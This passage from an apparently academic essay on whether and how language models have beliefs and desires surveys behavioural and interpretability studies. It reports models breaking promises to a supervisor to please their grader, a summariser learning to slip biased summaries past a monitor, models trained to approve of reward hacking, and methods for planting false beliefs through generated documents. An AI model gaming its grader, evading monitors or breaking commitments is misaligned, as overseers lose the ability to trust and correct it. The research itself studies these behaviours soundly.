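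The choice of believer affects what counts as evidence, although Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers it a dead end to ask where the thing we talk to is located. Suppose the model names the Danube to the novelist and the Vltava to everyone else. If the network is the believer, it has contradicted itself, which suggests that it was pleasing the novelist or playing along with her story. If each conversation has its own believer, there is no contradiction, and the one talking to the novelist may have been sincerely mistaken because her draft misled it. An interpreter can therefore defend the hypothesis of a mistake by changing the believer, without changing any credence, utility or truth condition.

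Goldstein and Levinstein describe both options in their discussion of instability. We could say that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that there is one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the differences between its answers are evidence of lying.

Researchers can reduce this difficulty by copying the novelist's conversation just after the Danube reply and asking a different question in each copy. The copies have the same history, so any belief present when the conversation was copied should be present at the start of each one. A new question can still change the belief, but researchers no longer need to compare the novelist's conversation with unrelated ones.

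Other conversations may still be relevant, even if each has its own believer. If conversations that run on the same network are of one kind, like Lewis's calculators, then how a state usually functions in them is evidence of what it represents in the novelist's conversation.

Personas raise a different problem. Suppose the novelist asks for a scene in which a guide insists that the river is the Danube and a tourist insists that it is the Vltava. A reader can predict what each would say next. If predictability were enough for belief, both characters would have beliefs until the scene ended. We don't say this of characters in human novels, because the author's beliefs and aims explain their words better. An interpretationist can say the same here if there is something to interpret as their author, such as the helpful assistant persona that most chatbots adopt by default.

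Some systems keep written notes that last beyond a single conversation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that for such a system, to believe something would most plausibly be to have a sentence with that content in its memory. The believer could then be the system together with its notes, and could outlast any one conversation.

The best choice of believer may depend on what the interpreter is trying to explain. If a network names the Vltava in nearly every conversation where nobody has mentioned another river, the interpreter can reasonably ascribe that belief to the network itself. Goals that appear only after a particular prompt are better ascribed to the conversation or the persona. The assistant talking to the novelist might therefore want to protect her story even though the network has no such general goal. It might still share the belief about the Vltava found in other conversations.

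## Experiments that infer a language model's beliefs from its decisions

Anyone who infers a language model's beliefs from its decisions has to assume something about its goals or about what its words mean. Several recent experiments state these assumptions precisely enough to examine. Each experiment holds part of an interpretation fixed and infers another part, so its conclusions depend largely on whether the researchers had good reason to hold the first part fixed.

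### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one number could explain a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile but isn't told whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, it reads a transcript and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it reads about two conditions in a survey experiment and forecasts whether the first produced a higher average response than the second.

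Each case comes with 16 prompts. Three ask how likely something is: as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 specify when to act, in three ways that should lead to the same choice. For example:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent.
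- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Smolin and Wilder also used thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 percent, with matching costs and bets.

For each case they inferred a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. To test it on cases they had not used for fitting, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put roughly 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weak models.

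In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted kinds of decisions that they had not used to fit the choice rule. They fitted the rule to decisions under two of the three ways of specifying when to act and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. Predictions remained accurate for the strongest models but became considerably worse for weaker ones.

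This is good evidence that a common factor guides all of a strong model's answers about a case, but that factor might not be a credence. For instance, a general sense of how alarming a patient's profile is would raise both the stated probability and the tendency to recommend screening. The decisions with stated thresholds and odds help distinguish a credence from such a general sense, because a model can follow those instructions only if it compares its estimate with a number.

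The method also assumes that the model has the same belief about a case whichever prompt it receives. To test this, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models write several pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. The likelihood answers and decisions also predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. So a model's belief partly depends on the conversation, although evidence from one conversation usually helped to predict answers in another.

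### How belief trades off against the threshold for acting

The rule that connects z with a yes-or-no decision uses logits. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so 0.5 has logit 0, and 0.8, with odds of 4 to 1, has logit 1.39. If Pr(a = 1) is the probability that the model chooses to act, the rule is:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β × logit(z)

The number β measures how strongly the decision responds to the belief, and α measures how ready the model is to act. The model's threshold is the value of z at which it is as likely to act as not, which occurs when logit(z) = −α/β.

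Choices alone can't separate z from α. Add any number k to logit(z) in every case and subtract βk from α:

(α − βk) + β × [logit(z) + k] = α + β × logit(z)

Every choice probability stays the same. The table shows three patients, with β = 1 and k = 1:

| Patient | Belief that the patient is ill, with α = 0 | Revised belief, with α = −1 | Probability of recommending screening, on both |
|---|---|---|---|
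| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

On the original figures, the model's threshold is 0.5, which makes sense if needless screening and a missed case are equally bad. On the revised figures, it is 0.73, which makes sense if needless screening is about 2.7 times as bad. The revised figures make the model more pessimistic about the patients but also more reluctant to screen them, so the change in utility compensates for the change in credence. Adding the other 12 decisions doesn't help, because each has its own α and β, and the interpreter can adjust every α in the same way.

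Smolin and Wilder set the scale using the prompt that asks for a numerical probability. They assume that a model with a belief of 0.5 will, on average, report 0.5. This assumption concerns meaning and sincerity, since the revised interpretation would fit just as well if the model said "50 percent" when its credence was 0.73. They take the payoffs from the instructions, but in their main analysis they don't require the fitted thresholds to match those payoffs.

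The rough match between the thresholds for the strongest model examined this way is therefore informative. Suppose the model follows an instruction to screen patients when its stated probability reaches about 20 percent, and starts accepting the bet that gains 4 points or loses 1 at about the same stated probability. A defender of the revised beliefs could say that the model uses "20 percent" for what we call 40 percent, which would explain both its reports and its response to the stated threshold. But the bet specifies points instead of a percentage, so the defender must also say that the model minds losing a point about 2.7 times as much as the instructions imply. These two oddities would have to cancel out, and the simpler explanation is that the model understands percentages and accepts the stated payoffs.

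The trade-off is harder to resolve for weaker models. They often need a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. The model might also become less confident when the prompt mentions a bet, or it might not use the payoffs at all. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) provides some evidence for the last possibility. The models in that study gave useful estimates of their confidence but mostly kept answering when the prompt set a high penalty for mistakes, even though declining to answer would have served them better. An interpreter who assumed that the models were taking the penalties into account would wrongly conclude that they were confident.

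Smolin and Wilder also have to restrict how z leads to answers because, as they point out, one number could otherwise "encode arbitrary behavior". Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible patterns, so someone could divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into 8,192 slices and assign one pattern to each. The value of z would then determine every decision without being anything like a belief. Their rule excludes this by requiring the probability of acting to rise steadily with z. They also tried more flexible rising curves and a version with two hidden numbers, but neither made detectably better predictions. This supports the simple rule as a description of these models, although flexible curves would leave even more freedom to choose the scale of z.

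In a blog post, Wilder accepts that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour, and sees no way to avoid relying on some standard of rationality. Davidson adopted the principle of charity for a similar reason.

### Testing stated probabilities without knowing the utilities

In an earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid assuming payoffs. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then checked whether the stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind the diagnoses, whatever the model's utilities.

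One condition is that the stated probability reflects all the information about the patient that the model's decision reveals. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.3 probability of being ill and diagnoses the illness in twenty of them. If those twenty are ill more often than the other eighty, the model used information that it left out of the stated probability. The other condition is that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards acts that are relatively better if the patient is ill.

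Yamin and colleagues prove that a model's answers meet both conditions exactly when they match those of some roughly rational agent that believes the stated probabilities. Such an agent may choose somewhat randomly, but it must favour acts with higher expected utility.

They tested four models on four medical tasks, and all 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. The failures were fairly small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Adding these models' decisions to their stated probabilities improved predictions of who was ill by about 5 or 6 percent on average, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, one clearly violated it, and the other six were compatible with choices that never shifted the wrong way.

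Yamin and colleagues assume that utility depends only on the act and on whether the patient is ill. Without this restriction, an interpreter could attribute to the model a separate desire to do whatever it did for each patient. But the restriction also excludes some reasonable preferences. If a model diagnoses older patients more readily, it may think they are more likely to be ill, or it may think that missing an illness is worse at that age. Yamin and colleagues say that nothing observable distinguishes a preference that tracks the illness in this way from a belief about the illness, and they choose to count it as belief. This convention is sensible for a test, but it doesn't show whether the model has the belief or the preference.

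Their conditions also don't determine the scale of a model's beliefs. Suppose a model consistently understates its credences, reporting 0.2 when its credence is 0.4 and 0.5 when it is 0.73. Each reported number still corresponds to one credence, and higher numbers to higher credences, so the understatement can't make the model fail. Even a model that reported 0.2 for 0.8 and 0.8 for 0.2 could pass, if the interpreter also reversed which acts the model is taken to consider better when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues accept that a capable model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs, and describe a pass as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it.

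### Incoherent probabilities and inconsistent bets

Credences should also be consistent with one another. If a model thinks half of all patients with a certain profile smoke, and gives the smokers a 0.3 probability of illness and the non-smokers 0.1, it should give 0.2 to a patient with that profile whose smoking habits it doesn't know. Yamin and colleagues found that models typically departed from this rule much more than statistical predictors trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this test.

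*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from separate conversations often fail to add up to 1, or change when the prompt describes the same event in different words. The stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue, but this is weaker evidence of stable credences, because a model can read its earlier answers and make the later ones agree with them. When they didn't write out their reasoning, the models also failed to revise their probabilities accurately in response to evidence. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that models don't consistently follow the standard rules for revising probabilities. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models followed those rules more consistently, at least among models trained only to predict text.

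These failures are a good reason not to treat every stated probability as an exact credence. They don't show that the models have no beliefs, since people's probabilities are often incoherent too. Smolin and Wilder can allow for some incoherence by treating each answer as a noisy measurement of z.

Models' statements can also conflict with their actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared the confidence models state in ordinary question-and-answer tests with their behaviour in interactive tasks, and found that the two don't align. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that states that an event is 60 percent likely but rejects a bet on it at 2 to 1. At that probability, a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1 has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the model should accept it.

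Suppose a model says a claim is 60 percent likely to be true but rejects a bet that gains 2 points if the claim is true and loses 1 if it is false. An interpreter could conclude that the model's credence is below one third, or keep the 60 percent and conclude that, for this model, losing a point is more than three times as bad as gaining a point is good. The second explanation implies that the model should also reject a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1 whenever it states a probability below about 43 percent. If it accepts such bets when it states 25 percent, that explanation fails unless the interpreter changes something else. One mismatch between statement and action therefore gives little evidence about which part of the interpretation is wrong, but a series of bets can give more.

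### Fitting utilities to models' choices

Some researchers have started with a model's goals instead. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

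They then assigned each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 percent of the time. The fitted utilities predicted other choices more accurately for larger models. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, occurred in less than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models. In the most widely discussed result, GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

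As in Jeffrey's theory, these utilities depend partly on what the model expects to come with each outcome. A preference between saving lives in two countries might therefore reflect how much the model values the lives, or what it expects to follow from saving them. To read the exchange rate as a comparison of the lives themselves, Mazeika and colleagues must assume that the model expects the outcomes to be otherwise alike. The prompt doesn't specify that they are, and its reference to an "implied" state of the world gives the model reason to consider what else would be true.

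Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by the stated probabilities. Davidson's interpreter couldn't describe such gambles to a stranger, but a researcher who takes the model's English at face value can describe them to the model. If the model believes the stated odds, the lotteries provide a scale for its utilities.

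Researchers could then use that scale to infer credences. Suppose a party has two possible candidates, and a model assigns utility 4 to a victory by one, 0 to a victory by the other, and 1 to a victory by the party. The model's credence that the candidate it prefers would be the winner, if the party won, must then be 0.25. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities for uncertain events of this kind came closer to the expected values. But the calculation is only as reliable as the assumption that the model treats "an even chance" as a credence of 0.5 and values lotteries by their expected utility.

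What a model's choices show about its preferences also depends on how it makes mistakes. If it chooses one outcome 90 percent of the time, it may have a moderate preference and choose somewhat randomly, or it may have a very strong preference but pick at random in a fifth of its answers, half of which would then go against that preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the preferences and a rule for such lapses at the same time. Varying the stakes can help to separate the two explanations, because larger stakes should reduce errors that come from weak preferences but not random lapses. The researcher must still assume a particular form for the lapse rule.

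Later studies cast doubt on how much the fitted utilities show. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. Improving an outcome should never make a model less likely to choose it over a given alternative. The standard version of GPT-5.4 met this condition across all seven versions in 41 percent of comparisons with reasoning off and 59 percent with reasoning on. The test is strict, because one small drop in the model's likelihood of choosing an improved version counts as a failure. It also assumes that the changes are improvements by the tested model's own preferences. To support this assumption, Ajayi and colleagues kept only outcomes whose versions another model reliably ranked in the intended order, but the tested model might rank them differently.

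Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the incentive preferred the work done for the high-utility outcome 51 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better work 77 percent of the time, so the models were able to improve their work and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

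One explanation is that the stated preferences don't motivate the models. Another is that the models care about the outcomes but don't believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman have some evidence against the second explanation, because the models did worse work when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful than when it promised nothing. But training to avoid harmful requests could have produced that effect whether or not the models believed the promise.

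The results also depend on which entity we treat as the believer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the context in which people use a model changes the preferences it expresses. Utilities fitted to a model's answers to short, isolated questions may therefore describe how it answers such questions but not what it pursues in other conversations.

### Changing a belief to find out what a model seeks

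The most direct way to separate belief from desire is to change one and see how behavior changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test whether training had made models seek the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that wants to please the grader behaves identically to one that wants to do what the developers intend.

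Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. They then put both copies in a situation where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

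They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's model o3 from early and late in one training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version seems to give much more weight to what the grader wants. Both copies read that somebody important demands honesty, so a general reminder to be honest can't easily explain the difference. Telling a model about only one party's wishes would have been less informative. In preliminary tests with a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, documents about a European law led the model to infer that the leadership supported the law and to change its behaviour accordingly.

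Here the researchers hold the beliefs fixed and infer the goal, and an interpreter can still trade one against the other. Suppose pleasing the grader is worth w to a model, and it has credence p that the grader rewards completion and 1 − p that it rewards honesty. If nothing else matters to it, the advantage of completing the task over being honest is:

w × p − w × (1 − p) = w × (2p − 1)

A model with w = 10 and p = 0.75 and a model with w = 5 and p = 1 both get an advantage of 5. So the late version might have cared more about the grader than the early one did, or believed the documents more firmly.

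Højmark and colleagues considered whether the trend arose because later versions had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this and several other alternatives did not adequately explain it. In related tests on coding style, the grader's influence grew during training, while the way the model resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little. This supports their conclusion, but less strongly than it may seem, because a model that cares equally about users and leadership won't favour either just because it believes the documents more firmly.

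Højmark and colleagues have better support from copies of an open model that they trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which of these a copy had been trained to please. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weaker training, partly because other checks showed that it had learned its goal less thoroughly. The method also found a much larger response to the grader in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

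Højmark and colleagues are less sure that the new beliefs were active in every task. Some models could state the planted facts when asked directly but often failed to recall them while working. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results. If they tested an unfamiliar model and found no gap, they couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the planted belief had failed to affect its decisions.

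## Whether a model's internal states settle what it believes

When a planted belief seems to have no effect on a model's decisions, researchers can still look for it inside the network. They can read every weight and every activation, which is a number the network computes from its weights while processing a prompt. Nobody can examine a living brain so completely. But it is hard to work out which weights or activations, if any, amount to a belief.

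Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as a new version of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour, and Lewis's from all the physical facts about Karl. Chalmers's interpreter has to solve for a system's attitudes from the computational facts about it: its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, which would keep a running list of what a system judges and wants. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

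Researchers can already find patterns of activation that correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but a list of active concepts doesn't show what a model believes. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even identifying a whole proposition would not show that the model believes it, because the model might instead want it to be true or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

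### Information and use

According to Chalmers, most theories of what mental states represent rely on information, use or both. Information concerns what a state correlates with. For example, certain cells in the visual system represent edges because edges normally make them fire. Use concerns what a state leads to. If amplifying a pattern of activation makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. Causal and teleological accounts of content build on information, while interpretationists rely mostly on use. Chalmers thinks neither is enough, because information works poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves content indeterminate.

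A thermostat, which Chalmers counts as having goals and representations in a minimal sense, shows how use and information can work together. Suppose it compares a number that varies with the room, now 60, with a number set on the dial, 70, and turns on the heating because the first is lower. Going by use alone, an interpreter could say that it represents the room as being at 65 degrees and aims for 75, since only the difference between the numbers affects what it does. Information counts against this reading, because the thermostat is normally in this state when the room is at 60. It also helps show which number is the belief and which is the goal, because only one of them follows the room's temperature.

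In a language model, it is harder to tell beliefs from goals by the information that internal states carry, because a prompt can supply both. When a novelist writes that her hero is standing over the Danube in Prague, some pattern of activation may carry the information that her draft says so. The model could use that pattern as a description of Prague or as a guide to what she wants to hear.

### How probes and interventions work

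A probe is a small program that tries to read information from a network's activations. To build one for truth, as Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, researchers take these steps:

1. Give the model many sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary".
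2. Record the activations that each sentence produces at one layer, or stage, of the network.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels "true" and "false" from the activations, without seeing the sentences.
4. Test it on activations from new sentences.

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation in a layer by a fixed weight, adds up the results and classifies a sentence as true if the total is high enough. If it classifies new sentences accurately, the layer carries information about their truth or about something that usually goes with truth.

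To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives the opposite answer. They then let the network finish its computation and see whether the output changes as expected.

In the best-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. Chalmers describes how a probe could detect from the network's activations whether, for instance, there was a black tile on the square e4. When the researchers changed the activations to those for a white tile, the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile there. This is good evidence that the network represents the board, since the activations both carry information about the board and affect the moves.

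Friedman and Duede point out that researchers get very different results if they classify the tiles as the current player's and the opponent's instead of as black and white. The two classifications describe the same board to anyone who knows whose turn it is, so the choice between them is closer to the two ways of assigning a reference to "Rome" than to the disagreement about the farmer's credences. The experiment also avoided the trade-off between belief and desire. Everyone assumed that the network was trying to continue the game, so a change in its moves could count as a change in how it represented the board.

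Researchers now do similar experiments on truth in general. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe one in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and altered the activations that seemed to encode truth. If the model then does systematically worse, it was probably using those activations. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used a probe to measure how far models that had learned to assert a falsehood still represented the truth.

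Nobody has a method for identifying a model's goals that is as good as probing is for identifying its beliefs. Researchers need correct labels to train a probe, and Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to get them for goals without independently knowing what the system wants. Researchers may therefore be able to identify a model's beliefs with a probe but still have to infer its goals from its behaviour.

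### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state counts as a belief to the extent that it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. We can apply these standards to the model that told the novelist the Danube runs through Prague.

Suppose researchers find two patterns of activation in the model just after this reply. One, the Vltava state, marks "The Vltava runs through Prague" as true, and the other, the Danube state, marks "The Danube runs through Prague" as true. If the model was aiming to please, the Vltava state is its belief and the Danube state records what the novelist seems to think. If the model was mistaken, the Danube state is its belief and the Vltava state records something else, such as the claim usually found in encyclopedias.

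Accuracy requires a belief-like state to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Both candidates could pass on a list of well-known facts, since users and encyclopedias are usually right about these. The Vltava state would do better in conversations where the user is wrong, but anyone who thinks the novelist misled the model expects its beliefs to be less accurate there. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that many properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, coincide with truth on the available test questions. In their earlier work, probes that had been more than 80 percent accurate on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent when tested on sentences containing "not".

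To be coherent, a state must respect logic and mark a sentence the same way when it is reworded. If the Danube state marked only the novelist's exact words as true, and did not mark "Prague is not on the Danube" as false, it would probably be an echo of the prompt. But a carefully written novel is coherent too, so coherence can rule out an echo without showing whether the model believes the story or is keeping track of it.

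Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from cities to numbers to plants. Uniformity would favour the Vltava state if that state belonged to a general pattern for truth and the Danube state appeared only in conversations about novels. However, a model could also have a general pattern for whatever its user accepts. Herrmann and Levinstein add that uniformity partly reflects what interpreters find useful, because a model could track truth piecemeal.

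To meet the use requirement, a state must guide the model's output as a belief would. Suppose researchers suppress the Danube state and the model now names the Vltava. They may have corrected a mistaken belief, or they may have removed a record of the novelist's opinion that gave the model its reason to say "Danube". Both interpretations predict the result. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise the general difficulty that a truth-teller and a deceiver both do better with true beliefs but use them differently. An interpreter therefore needs some idea of the model's aims to recognise that it is using a state as a belief.

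Researchers could learn more from further interventions, altering each state in copies of the conversation that continue with different tasks, such as planning a boat trip. If changing the Vltava state altered the model's answers in all these tasks, while changing the Danube state altered only what the model told the novelist about her draft, it would be hard to argue that the model had been mistaken.

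### Whether looking inside breaks the tie

Internal evidence is most useful when two interpretations fit the same behaviour but require different processing. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been planning to get past the monitor, or it might just have acquired a habit. Planning requires some representation of the monitor, or at least of the penalty, that influences the summary. If researchers found such a representation and the bias disappeared when they disabled it, they would have good reason to prefer the planning explanation, even if both explanations predicted the same summaries.

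Looking inside a model could also exclude some of the absurd interpretations that Armstrong and Mindermann described. If a network gives each option a score and picks the highest, it isn't ignoring its scores and acting from a fixed list. But looking inside can't exclude the reversed interpretation, on which the score measures how bad an option is, because the processing is the same on both interpretations. The score counts as a measure of value because the network pursues the options that score highly, so the interpreter again relies on a principle that connects desire with action.

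*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, applies the argument for indeterminacy to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires make equally good sense of an agent's behaviour and internal organisation, there may be no unique log of them to recover, and the log researchers obtain will depend on choices they made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to select one set of beliefs and desires.

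We can write a rival log for Chalmers's chess program. Suppose it can take a certain draw or move its queen to f8, which will lead to either a win or a loss:

| | First log | Rival log |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that moving the queen wins | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of a win | 10 | 16 |
| Value of a draw | 6 | 6 |
| Value of a loss | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value of moving the queen | 8 | 8 |

Both logs explain why the program moves its queen. Suppose researchers find an internal number that is 0.8 in this position, and the program wins from about 80 percent of the positions in which the number is 0.8. Information then supports the first log over the second. This is the kind of constraint called for in the abstract, and it isn't arbitrary, because it connects the program's credences with the events they are about. The abstract gives no example of two logs that fit a real system's behaviour and internal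 states equally well, so it identifies a risk for thought logging but doesn't show that any real system has this problem.

The risk is greater if interpreters can decode activations however they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common method for showing that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the steps of the algorithm, then check that changing a step has the same effect in both. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions and with no limit on the map's complexity, any network can be matched to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. In one experiment, networks with random weights were matched perfectly to an algorithm for a language task that they couldn't do. Requiring the map to be linear prevents this, but evidence is growing that networks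 encode some information non-linearly.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found related problems in networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms could match the same network.

A linear map isn't always enough to settle credences either. Suppose a program assesses harvests as the farmer does. To compare prospects by Jeffrey's formula, it stores its credence in each kind of harvest and the product of that credence and the harvest's utility. For an excellent harvest, the credence is 0.2 and the product is 0.4. The rival credence of 0.28, which came from setting c to 0.2, equals the original credence plus c times the product (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4). The same formula, with the same c, gives the rival credences for the other harvests. A linear probe could therefore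 read the rival credences from the program's activations as easily as the original ones.

An intervention would provide stronger evidence. Suppose researchers make an excellent harvest more valuable to the program, and the products change while the stored credences stay the same. On the original interpretation, only the program's desires have changed. On the rival one, its credences about the harvest have changed too, whatever value the interpreter now gives to c. That would be a kind of wishful thinking, and an interpreter can reject it because beliefs should respond to evidence and not to what is at stake. Internal evidence can therefore decide even between these two interpretations, but only with a principle about belief that the activations don't supply.

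### Why internal methods need behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that researchers cannot establish such roles by looking at internal states in isolation. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. The accepted claim is coherent and guides what the barrister says, so a probe might well classify it as a belief. To tell the two apart, we have to look at other contexts, because beliefs respond to evidence and mostly stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with practical purposes. The model might likewise have accepted, for the purposes of the novelist's draft, that the Danube runs through Prague.

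They compare the situation with research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists who exposed the fish to signals across the whole body learned a good deal about how the fish communicate, but missed how they filter signals from prey. The scientists discovered this mechanism only after watching the fish hunt and using the narrower signals that prey produce.

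Friedman and Duede accept the use of probes, but want researchers to study a model's behaviour across many kinds of conversation, and with different tools available, before deciding what to look for inside it. Estimates of belief from a model's answers, such as Smolin and Wilder's, could guide that search. Friedman and Duede's argument is convincing about what makes a state a belief, but behaviour alone isn't enough, because it may not show whether the loan model was planning or acting from habit.

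### Planting a fact and looking for it inside

Some experiments compare internal and behavioural evidence by training a model to accept a false claim, then testing how far its behaviour and internal states reflect that claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, usually training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on one at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents written as if the claim were true and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350.

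The trained models used most of the claims in tasks that didn't mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, the models gave up the claims only slightly more often. They held the least plausible claims less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

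Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. For most of the planted claims, it classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false. It did much the same for models that had received only a persuasive prompt and no training, although those models often abandoned the claim in a debate. The probe alone therefore couldn't distinguish a stable belief from one the model would soon abandon, as Friedman and Duede would expect.

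A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true claims planted in it, and 20 facts that the researchers had left alone. For each of the 60, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate truth from falsehood, then tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probe detected. The generated documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have been detecting traces of that.

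Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, added a test of how a planted belief affects later learning. They trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as compatible with good conduct. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, held this view when challenged and approved of its own attempts at it.

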